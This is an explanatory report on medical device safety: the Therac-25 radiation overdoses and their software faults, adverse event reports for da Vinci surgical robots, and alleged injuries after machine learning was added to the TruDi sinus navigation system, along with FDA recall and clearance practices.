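The second fault was in a routine that ran several hundred times while the machine was being set up. Each pass added one to a stored number called Class3, and the software checked the turntable only when that number was not zero. But Class3 was stored in one byte, which can hold only the values 0 to 255, so every 256th pass reset it to 0. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, with the turntable still in the field-light position, the software could allow the beam to come on.

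If each press is equally likely to fall on any of the 256 passes, independently of the other presses, and only that pass determines whether the check is skipped, then each press has a 255/256 chance of avoiding a skipped check. The chance of at least one skipped check in n presses is therefore 1 − (255/256)^n.

| Presses of "set" | Chance of at least one skipped check |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 20 | 7.5% |
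| 100 | 32% |
| 177 | 50% |
| 500 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 98% |

An engineer who tested the button 20 times would probably see nothing wrong. At 30 presses a day, a clinic would have a 50% chance of a skipped check within six working days.

A skipped check harms someone only if the turntable is in the wrong place, and the real risk was probably well below the formula's estimate. Rose reports that the Kennestone machine had given 20,000 irradiations before its first accident. If operators had pressed "set" during even a tenth of them, the formula would predict about eight skipped checks there, but no such series of injuries became known. Perhaps the presses weren't evenly spread, or the accident required another condition that AECL didn't describe.

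AECL's correction was simple. The software would give Class3 a fixed value other than zero on every pass, instead of adding one.

Rose blames this counter for the Hamilton accident and both Yakima accidents. Leveson and Turner treat it as the established cause of only the second Yakima accident, although an FDA official thought the Hamilton accident probably had the same cause. The matching stripes make the counter a plausible cause of the first Yakima injury, but nobody can now prove it.

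### Safety figures that left out the software

AECL had analysed the machine's safety in March 1983 using a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it and gives each a probability. The company assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and left any remaining ones out of the analysis. It also noted, correctly, that programs don't wear out, but a design error is present from the first day.

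The fault tree included a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy and one of 4 × 10⁻⁹ that it would select the wrong mode. These figures seem to have covered only hardware faults inside the computer, and AECL did not justify either. If the first was a probability per treatment, hospitals giving 100 million treatments a year would see the wrong energy about once in 1,000 years, whereas the machine in Tyler produced two mismatched beams in three weeks.

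The claim that the switch repair had made the machine 100,000 times safer was even less credible. If the switch had caused 90% of the risk, a perfect repair would have made the machine only ten times safer, because the other 10% would remain. For the repair to make it 100,000 times safer, all the other causes together could have contributed no more than one part in 100,000 of the original risk. Yet AECL told the FDA that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause of the accident".

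A physicist at Yakima wrote afterwards that, given an improvement of this size, the staff had not believed the accelerator could have malfunctioned. They looked for other explanations for the woman's burns, and the hospital kept using the machine.

Operators learned to ignore the Therac-25's warnings. Many error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. At one clinic, a therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that her instructors had told her of "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. Her decision to press P was understandable, because doing so had always worked before and the machine allowed it up to five times before requiring a full reset.

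### The same fault in the Therac-20

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago's radiation therapy center, wondered whether his Therac-20 had the same fault. The center used the machine for teaching, and he had noticed that whenever a new class of students arrived, fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week. The students made unusual corrections at the keyboard, and Borger found that certain sequences of edits set off the same programming error as at Tyler. On the Therac-20, however, protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

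For years, the fault had only blown a few fuses in Chicago. The hardware had also hidden it, since a blown fuse wouldn't lead anyone to look for a deadly programming error. The Therac-20's good record reflected the whole machine, including its circuits, so it was weak evidence that the software would be safe without them.

*Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* used mathematical models and found the Therac-20 strictly more robust than the Therac-25 to departures from the expected sequence of commands. It also showed that a software change could remove the race condition by refusing the command to fire until the filter was in place, though a fix for one race condition would not have helped with the counter. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) again found that selecting the mode a second time was the weak point, while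 extra presses of the enter key were harmless. Such methods could help designers find similar faults before anyone is hurt, though these researchers already knew what had gone wrong.

### How users and regulators forced a remedy

US hospitals had no legal duty at the time to report such injuries, and the FDA first heard what had happened in Tyler from the Texas health department. On April 15, 1986, AECL wrote to its customers telling them to stop using the cursor-up key, remove its cap and tape over the contacts. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger. On May 2, the agency declared the machine defective and demanded a plan to correct it.

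Canadian officials had been asking since November 1985 for dose faults to end a treatment completely and for an independent device to check the turntable. AECL only reduced the number of times an operator could press P from five to three, and it did not install the device. The device would probably have prevented the last overdose, but it might not have helped at Tyler, where the turntable was in a permitted position and the beam was wrong.

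The hospital physicists had begun sharing information by telephone, and in the summer of 1986 they formed a users' group at their professional association's annual conference. They started a newsletter and complained to AECL about how little it told them. Some hospitals had already added safeguards without waiting for the company. The Vancouver clinic had added its own interlock, which AECL called redundant. Before treating any patients with its machine, Princess Margaret Hospital in Toronto fitted a monitor to stop excessive doses.

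The Therac-25 stayed in use for nine months after the FDA declared it defective, and the sixth overdose happened during that time. Gordon Symonds, a Canadian regulator, told Rose that it was difficult to tell a hospital not to use the machine because that meant telling patients they could not have their treatment. In February 1987, after the second Yakima accident, the American and Canadian authorities coordinated their response and had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine use.

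The users, AECL and regulators from both countries met in Toronto that March. The physicists insisted on hardware protection whatever AECL did to the software, and according to Symonds the meeting reached a consensus in a day. AECL still would not let users see the program's source code. The FDA also had to keep checking the company's work, and one reviewer noticed that AECL's test results appeared to show that the fix for the Tyler fault didn't work. AECL said a technician had filled in the form incorrectly.

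The final plan, in July 1987, included a circuit that cut off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation, independently of the software. The old software had needed three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. The new circuit detected excessive radiation whatever the cause, so it could protect patients not only from the known faults, such as a bad edit or a counter at zero, but also from faults that nobody had found yet. AECL added a separate turntable sensor and blocked the beam in the field-light position. It also replaced the cryptic messages and required operators to re-enter the treatment settings after every dose fault.

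David Judd, a physicist at Yakima, then tried to cause an accident on the repaired machine, using a piece of hard plastic in place of a patient. According to Rose, Judd and an AECL representative disconnected the safety devices one by one, reactivated the cursor key and reloaded the old software. A monitor that measured the dose in each pulse still shut the machine down. Yakima had been installing an extra monitor of this kind, which was optional for other clinics, so the result may not apply to every repaired machine.

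Rose found no further accidents by mid-1994. At the earlier rate of six in about four years, there would have been around ten more, so the remedy as a whole almost certainly worked. But a circuit that detects excessive pulses cannot detect a beam aimed at the wrong place or a dose that is too low.

### Later views of the accidents

Thirty years after the last overdoses, Leveson (2017) argued in *The Therac-25* that engineers were still replacing hardware safeguards with software and confusing reliability with safety. A program can do exactly what its designers specified and still hurt someone if they specified the wrong thing. Leveson attributes almost all software-related accidents to flawed requirements rather than coding errors, which makes the Therac-25's coding errors unusual. She also thought the FDA's first response was impressive but its follow-through was weak, and that it emphasized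 reporting accidents more than preventing them.

Leveson would not use probability estimates for systems that contain software. She cites the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that people can verify. No submarine covered by the programme has been lost since it began in 1963. The record is impressive, but a programme like that changes many things at once, so we can't tell how much the ban on probabilities contributed. Her objection is convincing for design errors, whose frequency nobody can measure in advance, but weaker for parts such as switches and brakes, which wear out at measurable rates.

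*Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), by a medical physicist, puts some of the blame on the poor user interface, an obscure error message and the machine's failure to shut down permanently when something was clearly wrong. Leveson and Turner had called the interface "a side issue". Both views have some merit. At Yakima in 1987, each of the two bursts probably delivered 4,000 to 5,000 rads. A permanent shutdown after the first would have halved the dose, but the patient would still have received about 50 times the prescribed amount. To protect him fully, a safeguard would have had to act within a pulse or two.

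According to Douglas Moseley, a physicist who worked at AECL as a student in 1987, all manufacturers made the beam monitoring on later accelerators independent of the machine's other functions. He was writing in *Software engineers develop better clinical applications than physicists with coding skills* (Moseley, Park and Wang, 2026), a debate about who should write hospital software now that AI can produce much of the code. Moseley worries that if a lone physicist uses AI to write a program and also devises its tests, a single misunderstanding could affect both. His opponent, Yang Kyun Park, replies that such programs can be safe for small, well-defined jobs if other people review and validate them. Both agree that AI-written code needs an independent check. As far as the surviving documents show, the Therac-25's software never had one before it went into hospitals.

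## Surgical robots: what device reports show

A surgeon controls and watches every movement of the da Vinci, the best-known surgical robot, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical. Operators of the Therac-25, by contrast, sometimes couldn't see the patient. The da Vinci surgeon sits at a console near the operating table and looks at a magnified, three-dimensional picture from a camera inside the body. Robot arms pass instruments through small cuts, and software translates the surgeon's hand movements into smaller movements of the instruments.

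FDA's *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* (2015) describes help with complex tasks in confined parts of the body as one possible benefit of these devices. But with earlier models, surgeons had to judge mostly by eye how hard they were pulling on tissue. New instruments for the da Vinci 5 let surgeons feel that force, and Intuitive (2026) has obtained the CE mark required to sell the instruments in Europe.

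Malfunctions can harm the patient even if the surgeon makes no mistakes. Parts of an instrument can break or burn off and fall into the body. Many instruments use electricity to cut and seal tissue, and a crack in the insulating cover can let the current jump, or arc, to tissue the surgeon did not mean to touch. An instrument can also move without a command or fail to respond to one, and the camera picture can disappear. The robot's safety checks can also detect a problem and stop the robot with a system error. A restart clears some of these errors, but others end the robotic part of the operation.

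### Fourteen years of reports

Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, also contributed to a large study of these faults, *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016). It analysed 10,624 adverse event reports from 2000 to 2013 in MAUDE, the FDA's public database. An adverse event report notifies a regulator that a device was involved in a death, injury or malfunction, but doesn't establish the cause. The reports covered 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions, and the other 1,028 had a different label or none. American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in that time, or roughly 164 for every report.

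In 1,104 of the events (10.4%), the team had to interrupt the operation. Teams restarted the robot in 3.1% of all events, converted to surgery without it in 7.3% and rescheduled the operation in 2.5%. Some did more than one of these, for example by trying a restart before converting. The type of fault made a big difference:

| Fault | Reports | Share of all reports | Restarted | Converted | Rescheduled |
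|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 14.7% | 3 | 38 | 5 |
| Arcing or damaged tip covers | 1,111 | 10.5% | 2 | 18 | 0 |
| Unintended instrument operation | 1,078 | 10.1% | 31 | 93 | 21 |
| System errors | 536 | 5.0% | 231 | 330 | 133 |
| Lost or poor video | 275 | 2.6% | 53 | 145 | 94 |

When broken pieces fell into the patient, the surgical team usually searched for them and then continued the operation. System errors and video problems appeared in 7.4% of the reports but 59% of the conversions. Arcing rarely stopped an operation, but the reports of it included 193 injuries, the most for any fault in the table.

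The study's abstract gives 8.6% for unintended operation, but its table gives 10.1%. The abstract's figure may come from the wrong column, because 8.6% is also the share of unintended-operation cases that ended in conversion. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (2026) repeats the 8.6%.

### Getting numbers out of free text

Most of the useful detail in MAUDE is in descriptions that manufacturers and hospitals write in their own words. Alemzadeh and colleagues searched more than 2.9 million records for the names of robots and their makers, then removed duplicates. They wrote software to find words describing injuries, operations, instruments and faults, and to work out how the words were related using grammar rules. The software also had to recognise negatives, since "no patient injury" contains the word "injury". The researchers checked the results of each step by hand.

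This work found 160 events in which a patient was injured but the reporter had filed the case as a malfunction or "other". *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* (2024) used a neural network to sort 4,568 reports by whether the patient was harmed. Such tools save a lot of reading, but they can't recover what a reporter left out, and only 54% of the reports in the 2016 study identified the type of operation.

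### Why 144 deaths are not 144 people killed by robots

Only five of the 144 death reports described a malfunction. Alemzadeh and colleagues also manually reviewed 86 death reports from 2000 to 2012. The reporters attributed 43 deaths to the inherent risks of surgery, 10 to the patient's health or medical history and 6 to mistakes by surgeons or staff. The other 27 reports gave no usable explanation. At least 64 of the patients died after the operation, often from infection or heavy bleeding, which can also kill patients after surgery without a robot.

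These explanations deserve some caution because manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of all the reports in the study, and they have a reason to blame something other than their product. A mistake attributed to a surgeon may also have started with a confusing control. The number of deaths caused by robots could be above or below five, and the reports aren't enough to determine it.

MAUDE also misses many events. Studies by individual hospitals found malfunctions in an average of 3% of robotic operations, about six times the rate in the database. Changes in reporting can also distort the trend. Between 2006 and 2013, the annual number of reports rose about 32-fold while operations rose tenfold, so reports per operation roughly tripled. Two events may explain part of that increase: Intuitive changed how it reported broken instruments in 2012, and safety concerns were in the news in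 early 2013. Reported injuries and deaths stayed at about 83 per 100,000 operations from 2007 onwards.

### Heart surgery and hysterectomies

In the study's data for 2007 to 2013, heart, chest, head and neck surgery had 52.2 reported deaths per 100,000 operations, compared with 5.7 for gynaecology, urology and general surgery. Conversions were about three times as common (89.7 against 29.2). The difference in injuries was much smaller (91.0 against 71.5) and could be due to chance.

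Heart patients are usually sicker than people having a hysterectomy, and their surgeons had less practice with the robot. The researchers also had to estimate the number of heart, chest, head and neck operations by subtracting the other specialties from the total. The higher reported death rate is only about 1 in 1,900. Heart and lung operations commonly kill around one patient in 100, so most deaths after robotic ones probably never led to device reports.

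The question matters again because Intuitive is returning to heart surgery. According to Kelly (2026), in *Intuitive expands push into cardiac market with CE mark*, the company had given the field little attention for decades because of the limits of its earlier robots.

### When stopping is dangerous

Like a ventilator, a surgical robot can endanger the patient when it stops. If it is holding a bleeding blood vessel closed and lets go, the patient bleeds. If it keeps its grip, the staff may struggle to remove the instrument. The safest state is often one in which the arms hold still, the picture stays on and staff can release the instruments by hand.

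The right response depends on the fault. An arm that moves by itself should stop at once, but a fault in an idle arm could wait until the surgeon has finished a stitch. If the picture disappears, the surgeon has to stop moving even if the arms still work.

Alemzadeh and colleagues describe a heart or chest operation in which an electronic part failed and caused an error that restarting could not clear. The robot detected the fault and entered the state its designers intended, but the team still needed to know what to do next. The surgeon decided to move the camera by hand instead of converting to a non-robotic procedure. The operation took a very long time, the carbon dioxide holding the body cavity open escaped, and the patient was injured. The researchers say that inadequate training and troubleshooting procedures contributed, and that the surgeon's decision may have too.

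### Finishing the operation without the robot

Conversion means finishing the operation without the robot, either by laparoscopy, with long hand-held instruments passed through small cuts, or by open surgery, through a larger cut. The assistant at the table first has to control any bleeding, release the instruments from the tissue and remove them. The staff then detach the robot and move it away. Meanwhile, the surgeon leaves the console, scrubs and puts on a sterile gown and gloves. Those minutes matter if the patient is bleeding heavily, so someone at the table must be able to act without the surgeon.

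Surgeons get little practice at converting from robotic to ordinary surgery. In *AUA 2025*, a report on a urology conference, Pham (2025) writes that surgeons converted 0.05% of operations with two da Vinci models in 2022. At that rate, a surgeon who performed 200 robotic operations a year would convert about once in ten years. Teams therefore need to rehearse conversions with a simulator or a dummy patient, and surgeons must keep up their skills in ordinary surgery. Keeping up those skills may be harder for a young surgeon who has done nearly everything with a robot.

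Surgical teams in the 2016 study found 1,019 malfunctions before the operation began. They postponed only 20 of these operations and converted two, presumably because a faulty instrument is easier to replace before it is inside a patient.

Alemzadeh and colleagues list inexperience with emergencies, poor training in particular features, wrong cable connections and wrong electrical settings among the factors that contributed to serious harm, and they call for uniform training standards. In the United States, each hospital decides which surgeons may use a robot, a process called credentialing, so two hospitals with the same machine can have different requirements. By July 2013, Intuitive faced more than two dozen lawsuits claiming that it had trained surgeons inadequately, though it had won the first two (ODT, 2013).

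### The corrections Intuitive did not report

Between January 2010 and December 2011, Intuitive received 134 complaints about tip covers, which insulate some electrical instruments, and filed 83 device reports, according to BioSpace's *FDA*. In October 2011, it wrote to hospitals with advice on using the covers and choosing electrical generators. Companies must tell the FDA about a correction made to reduce a health risk within 10 working days. Intuitive reported this one in April 2013, about 18 months later, while FDA staff were inspecting its headquarters.

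The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2013), dated July 16, listed three more corrections that Intuitive had failed to report as required. In one, the company had told hospitals that the robot was not cleared for thyroid removal. Another covered inspecting and flushing equipment, and the third included a warning against using the robot for surgery through the mouth in children. The FDA classified all four as Class II recalls, its middle level of severity. A recall doesn't always mean returning the product, and these consisted of letters and new instructions. The FDA had already raised the same kind of violation with Intuitive in 2002 and 2008.

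The FDA also objected to how Intuitive had dealt with surgical teams' common habit of cleaning electrical instruments that were still inside the patient. The company knew of injuries from this, and its instructions warned against it, but it could not show the inspector that the design took the habit into account. The FDA was right to object, because a warning is weak protection when the manufacturer knows that people ignore it.

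The FDA closed the case on April 25, 2014, after deciding that Intuitive had addressed the violations, according to FDAnews' *FDA Closes Out Intuitive Surgical’s Warning on Field Corrections*. This formally resolved the reporting problem, but it doesn't show that patients became safer. Alemzadeh and colleagues found that the rate of arcing reports stayed roughly constant to the end of 2013. But they used a cumulative rate, which would be slow to show any benefit from the 2011 letter.

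In one of the more routine recalls, Intuitive began correcting 30 da Vinci Si units in June 2013 because a factory test device had not worked properly (FDA, *Class 2 Device Recall da Vinci Si Surgeon Side Cart*, 2013).

### Rates since 2015

In *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery*, Hsieh and Huang (2025) counted 66,651 MAUDE reports from January 2015 to June 2025. There were 55.2 injuries and 3.1 deaths per 100,000 operations. The combined rate of 58.3 is lower than the older study's rate of about 83, but the improvement may not be real. Hsieh and Huang's total of 15.9 million operations appears to be worldwide, while the older study counted only American operations, and problems abroad may be less likely to be reported to an American database.

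MAUDE still misses many events that appear in Intuitive's own data. Pham describes an analysis of 1,835,192 operations performed worldwide with the da Vinci X and Xi in 2022. The robot displayed at least one fault alert in 2.45% of them. Surgeons converted about 50 operations per 100,000 to another surgical method and abandoned about 70. Hsieh and Huang's corresponding rates from MAUDE are 21.8 and 2.1 per 100,000. The years and models differ, but abandoned operations appear to be almost absent from the public reports.

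Serious harm from malfunctions seems to be rare. *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system* (Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani, 2025) combined 25 studies covering 3.3 million operations and estimated that malfunctions injured about one patient in 10,000.

Hsieh and Huang found that the da Vinci SP, which passes all its instruments through a single cut, had 29.9 times the rate of reported injuries of the X and Xi, and 6.2 times the rate of reported deaths. These ratios are large enough to deserve investigation, but surgeons use the SP for a different mix of operations, and hospitals may report problems with a newer device more readily.

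Evidence on other systems is more limited. *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies* (2024) reported malfunctions in 3.4% of 295 operations with the rival Senhance robot. The researchers judged that the robot had probably caused one bladder injury, which led to open surgery. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) found that hardware failures made up 55.7% of reported events involving robots used in hip replacements.

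A newer surgical robot isn't necessarily safer, and small studies can't show whether it is. *Comparative perioperative and oncological outcomes of the da Vinci Xi versus Si* (2026) pooled data on conversions to open surgery in 560 rectal cancer patients and found three with the newer Xi and two with the Si.

### Robots that perform steps themselves

Robots have done some surgical cutting by themselves for decades. In 1992, a robot at a Sacramento hospital milled a cavity in a patient's thigh bone for a hip replacement, following a plan. Bone is suitable because it is rigid and surgeons can clamp it in place, whereas soft tissue stretches, bleeds and moves as the patient breathes.

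Researchers have recently made progress with soft tissue too. In 2022, a team at Johns Hopkins University reported that its robot had sewn together sections of intestine in living pigs with little human help. In 2025, another Johns Hopkins team reported that a robot trained on recordings of surgery had clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight gallbladders from dead pigs, without a person stepping in. It succeeded all eight times, but with so few trials the true failure rate could still be as high as 31% (at 95% confidence), and the robot didn't have to deal with bleeding because the tissue was dead.

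Regulators are still working out how to judge surgical robots. Kelly's *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (2026) describes a 50-page draft, published by the FDA in September 2026, on what manufacturers should submit before selling a surgical robot, including information on software, delays between command and movement, and training. The draft doesn't cover autonomous robots or those that a surgeon controls from outside the operating room, according to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026). The FDA held a workshop on these two types on December 2 and 3. It has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*.

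Medmarc also reports that ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, will spend up to $175.3 million over five years on autonomous surgical robots, including some that treat strokes from inside the blood vessels. A stroke robot would be most valuable in a hospital that has no stroke specialist, but if it failed there, nobody could take over and guide the instruments by hand.

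## AI added to a surgical navigation system

Most of the AI that surgeons use today gives them information but doesn't do the cutting. One example is the TruDi Navigation System, which helps surgeons find their way around the sinuses. The company selling it added machine learning in 2021, and two patients who had strokes after sinus operations have since blamed the AI for their injuries.

Sinus surgeons work through the nostrils with a camera and long, thin instruments. In places, only a thin layer of bone separates the instruments from the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries, which carry blood to the brain. TruDi displays the tip of an instrument as an icon on a scan taken before the operation. According to FDA clearance documents reproduced by Innolitics, a pad generates a magnetic field that induces a current in a sensor at the instrument's tip, and the computer calculates the tip's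 position from that current. A tracker on the patient's forehead corrects for head movements. The surgeon uses a probe to line up the patient's face with the scan. The specified accuracy is 2 mm, and the average error in simulated operations was 1.1 mm.

If the tracker slips or the scan is badly lined up, the icon appears in the wrong place, but the screen can still look normal. Surgeons can check by touching a part of the nose they recognise and comparing that spot with the one shown on the screen, though this is harder when there is a lot of blood.

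Surgeons first used TruDi on patients in April 2018, according to MPO (2018). On September 30, 2021, Acclarent (2021), then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced a software package with two new machine-learning features. TruSeg labels structures such as the eyes and brain on the scan, so TruDi can alert the surgeon when an instrument approaches one of them. TruPath calculates the shortest route that reaches a target without crossing bone.

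As Acclarent described the two features, the magnetic tracking, rather than either feature, still calculates where the instrument is. If TruSeg labelled an artery wrongly, the surgeon might get no warning near it. The icon would mislead the surgeon if the tracking were wrong, even if TruSeg had labelled everything correctly.

### The reports and the lawsuits

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) brought the case to wide attention that February. The FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury involving TruDi in the roughly three years before the AI update, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events after it. At least ten people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and most of these cases allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were. In one case, the fluid that surrounds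 the brain leaked from the patient's nose, and in another the surgeon punctured the base of the skull.

The two stroke patients are suing in Texas. Erin Ralph had her operation on June 23, 2022, according to the AI Incident Database's *Erin Ralph*. She alleges that TruDi misdirected the surgeon, who injured a carotid artery. A clot formed, and surgeons later removed part of her skull to make room for her swelling brain. Donna Fernihough's carotid artery allegedly burst during an operation in May 2023, and she had a stroke the same day. She alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it to TruDi.

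Reuters could not verify the allegations because a court order protects much of the evidence. The same surgeon performed both operations, so the two cases are weaker evidence about the device than two from different hospitals would be. He was also a paid consultant to Acclarent. Fernihough alleges in the suit that the surgeon had warned the company about unresolved problems with the AI, but Reuters could not establish whether he did.

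Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" that the device or its AI had caused any injuries. Integra is right that adverse event reports can't prove the device caused an injury, but they don't rule it out either.

Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed TruDi. The 2020 clearance documents do name another Johnson & Johnson company, Biosense Webster (Israel), as the manufacturer. Both suits were still in progress in February 2026. *Dangerous Medical Device Recall*, from the law firm Morgan & Morgan, offers TruDi patients a free case evaluation. It dates a recall of the system to October 2025, but the recall number it gives belongs to a 2023 recall.

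### An update that did cause an error

The 2023 recall is the best evidence that new software made TruDi less accurate. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) describes a mismatch between the true position of the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, and its position on the screen. The fault was in software version 2.3.1 and affected 141 units. On September 21, 2023, Acclarent wrote to hospitals telling them to stop using the curette with the system until they had installed version 2.3.2. The FDA listed the cause as "Software Design Change".

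The recall record doesn't mention AI, and an ordinary programming change could have caused the same error. The error probably doesn't explain the strokes, because the recall concerned a curette, while Ralph's surgeon was using a balloon to widen a sinus opening and Fernihough had the same type of operation.

TruDi had displayed instruments incorrectly before it had any AI. In March 2019, Acclarent recalled three lots of suction instruments because calibration errors made the system show the tip pointing in the wrong direction, according to RecallCheck's *TruDi NAV Suction, TDNS090Z, 90 Degree Tip Angle*. Some of the later reports could therefore describe faults unrelated to machine learning.

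### How much of the rise could come from growth?

A rise from eight reports to at least 100 sounds damning, but TruDi was a new product in 2018, and surgeons presumably used it more each year. If the risk per operation and the habit of reporting had both stayed the same, the expected number of reports after the update would be:

**expected reports = 8 × (operations after the update ÷ operations before it)**

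The first period lasted about 41.5 months, from the first operations to the launch of the AI features. The second lasted about 50 months, assuming that Reuters' count ran to November 2025. Nobody has published the number of operations, so the figures below are only illustrations:

| Growth in the number of operations | Operations after ÷ before | Expected reports after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 10 |
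| The same increase every month, starting from zero | 3.9 | 31 |
| 50% a year | 5.9 | 47 |
| 80% a year | 12.2 | 97 |
| 100% a year | 18.7 | 149 |

Growth in use alone could produce about 100 reports only if it was very fast. If use grew 80% a year for more than seven and a half years, surgeons would be using TruDi nearly 90 times as often at the end as at the start. Use of a product that started at two hospitals and clinics might grow that fast, but the steadier growth in the second row seems at least as likely and would produce only 31 reports.

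Reporting habits may have changed too. If reports per operation tripled, as they roughly did for the da Vinci between 2006 and 2013, steady growth would produce about 93 reports, close to the number Reuters found. The 2023 recall letter asked hospitals to report any problems with the curette, which probably led to some extra reports. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one incident.

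The starting figure of eight is also uncertain. With so few reports, the underlying average could plausibly have been from about 3.5 to 16. Assuming steady growth and no change in reporting, the expected number of reports would be between 13 and 61.

The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence that the AI caused any injuries. To find out whether it did, investigators would need to know how many operations used each software version, when each incident happened as well as when it was reported, whether TruSeg or TruPath was switched on, and what the screen showed just before the injury. If most of the errors happened with both features off, the AI would be an unlikely cause. Integra could probably estimate the number of operations from its instrument sales, and publishing that estimate would support its case more than pointing out the limits of the reports.

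Other navigation systems went through the same changes in reporting, so they offer a possible comparison. *TruDi® Navigation System V3 (FG-2000-00)* includes an unofficial tally of 1,199 malfunction reports for all ear, nose and throat navigation systems. TruDi would account for less than a tenth of these, but we can't tell whether that is high or low without knowing each system's market share.

### Reports and recalls across AI devices

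Reuters also looked at the 1,357 devices then on the FDA's list of products that use AI. It found at least 1,401 reports about them from 2021 to October 2025, of which at least 115 (8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

The true number of AI errors could be higher or lower than 115. A program can crash for reasons unrelated to AI, while a hospital may record an AI error as a user's mistake. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one, and that some of the others came from data display problems. An outsider can't check that conclusion without the recordings. None of the reports mentioned an injury.

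Recalls are somewhat better evidence because a company has at least accepted that something needs correcting. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls, and 79 of the 182 (43.4%) came within a year of the device's clearance.

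The number 182 overstates how many separate problems there were, because the researchers counted a recall once for every device it covered. Reuters also described the 43% figure in a way that is easy to misread, as about twice the recall rate of all devices authorised under similar rules. The original comparison is about how early the recalls came. AI devices don't seem to be recalled more often than others. The best baseline comes from Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, who followed devices cleared through the FDA's usual route, called 510(k), between 2008 and 2017:

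| Devices | Number | Recalled at least once |
|---|---|---|
| AI devices (Lee and colleagues) | 950 | 6.3% |
| All 510(k) devices (Dubin and colleagues) | 28,246 | 10.7% |
| Radiology devices among these | 3,565 | 16.1% |

The radiology figure is probably the most relevant, since 78% of AI devices are for radiology, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. But many AI devices are new and have had less time to be recalled, so the gap will probably narrow.

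The early cluster of recalls seems to be real. A list full of new devices would also make recalls look early, because a device cleared in 2024 can't yet have had a late one, but Lee and colleagues used a method that allows for this. They estimated that 96.6% of devices avoid a recall for one year and 91.8% for five. The risk of a first recall was therefore 3.4% in the first year and averaged about 1.3% in each of the next four. This suggests that companies are finding problems in hospitals that they could have found before the sale.

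Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, and devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too quickly. A simpler explanation is that these companies sell far more units, so their customers have more chances to notice a fault.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 43 recalled devices out of 903, using data up to August 2024. Companies had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one, but the link with clinical evidence was weak after the researchers allowed for other differences. The link with hardware was much stronger. Companies had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with a physical machine, compared with 2.1%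 of software-only devices. Some of that gap must come from ordinary mechanical and electrical faults, but the combination also gives software more ways to go wrong, as TruDi's curette did. The most commonly reported problems with recalled products involved how people used them.

### How the FDA clears a changed device

To get 510(k) clearance, a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. This seldom requires a trial on patients. The FDA cleared version 2 of TruDi in January 2020 by comparing it with an earlier Acclarent system and a rival product. It cleared version 3 in July 2023 by comparing it with version 2. The documents for version 3, also reproduced by Innolitics, describe software tests, checks of the tracked position against that of a highly accurate robot, and simulated operations. The FDA required no clinical data and took 28 days to decide,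 according to *K231862 TruDi® Navigation System V3 (FG-2000-00)*.

A company needs a new clearance when it makes a change to a device that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The company makes that judgement itself at first, and if it decides the change is minor, it keeps a written justification on file. The 2021 AI features appear to have reached hospitals under the 2020 clearance. The 2023 documents compare version 3 directly with the version cleared in 2020 and list manual editing of the labels and a 3D view of the route as improvements, which suggests that the basic features were already there. If so, the FDA may not have reviewed the AI before surgeons began using it.

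These rules suit devices that change every few years. A company that retrains an AI model every few months would have to keep applying for clearance or keep deciding that the changes were minor. The FDA therefore lets companies file a predetermined change control plan with their application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the planned changes, set out the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their impact. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that the device must remain safe and effective, and that the recommendations are not binding.

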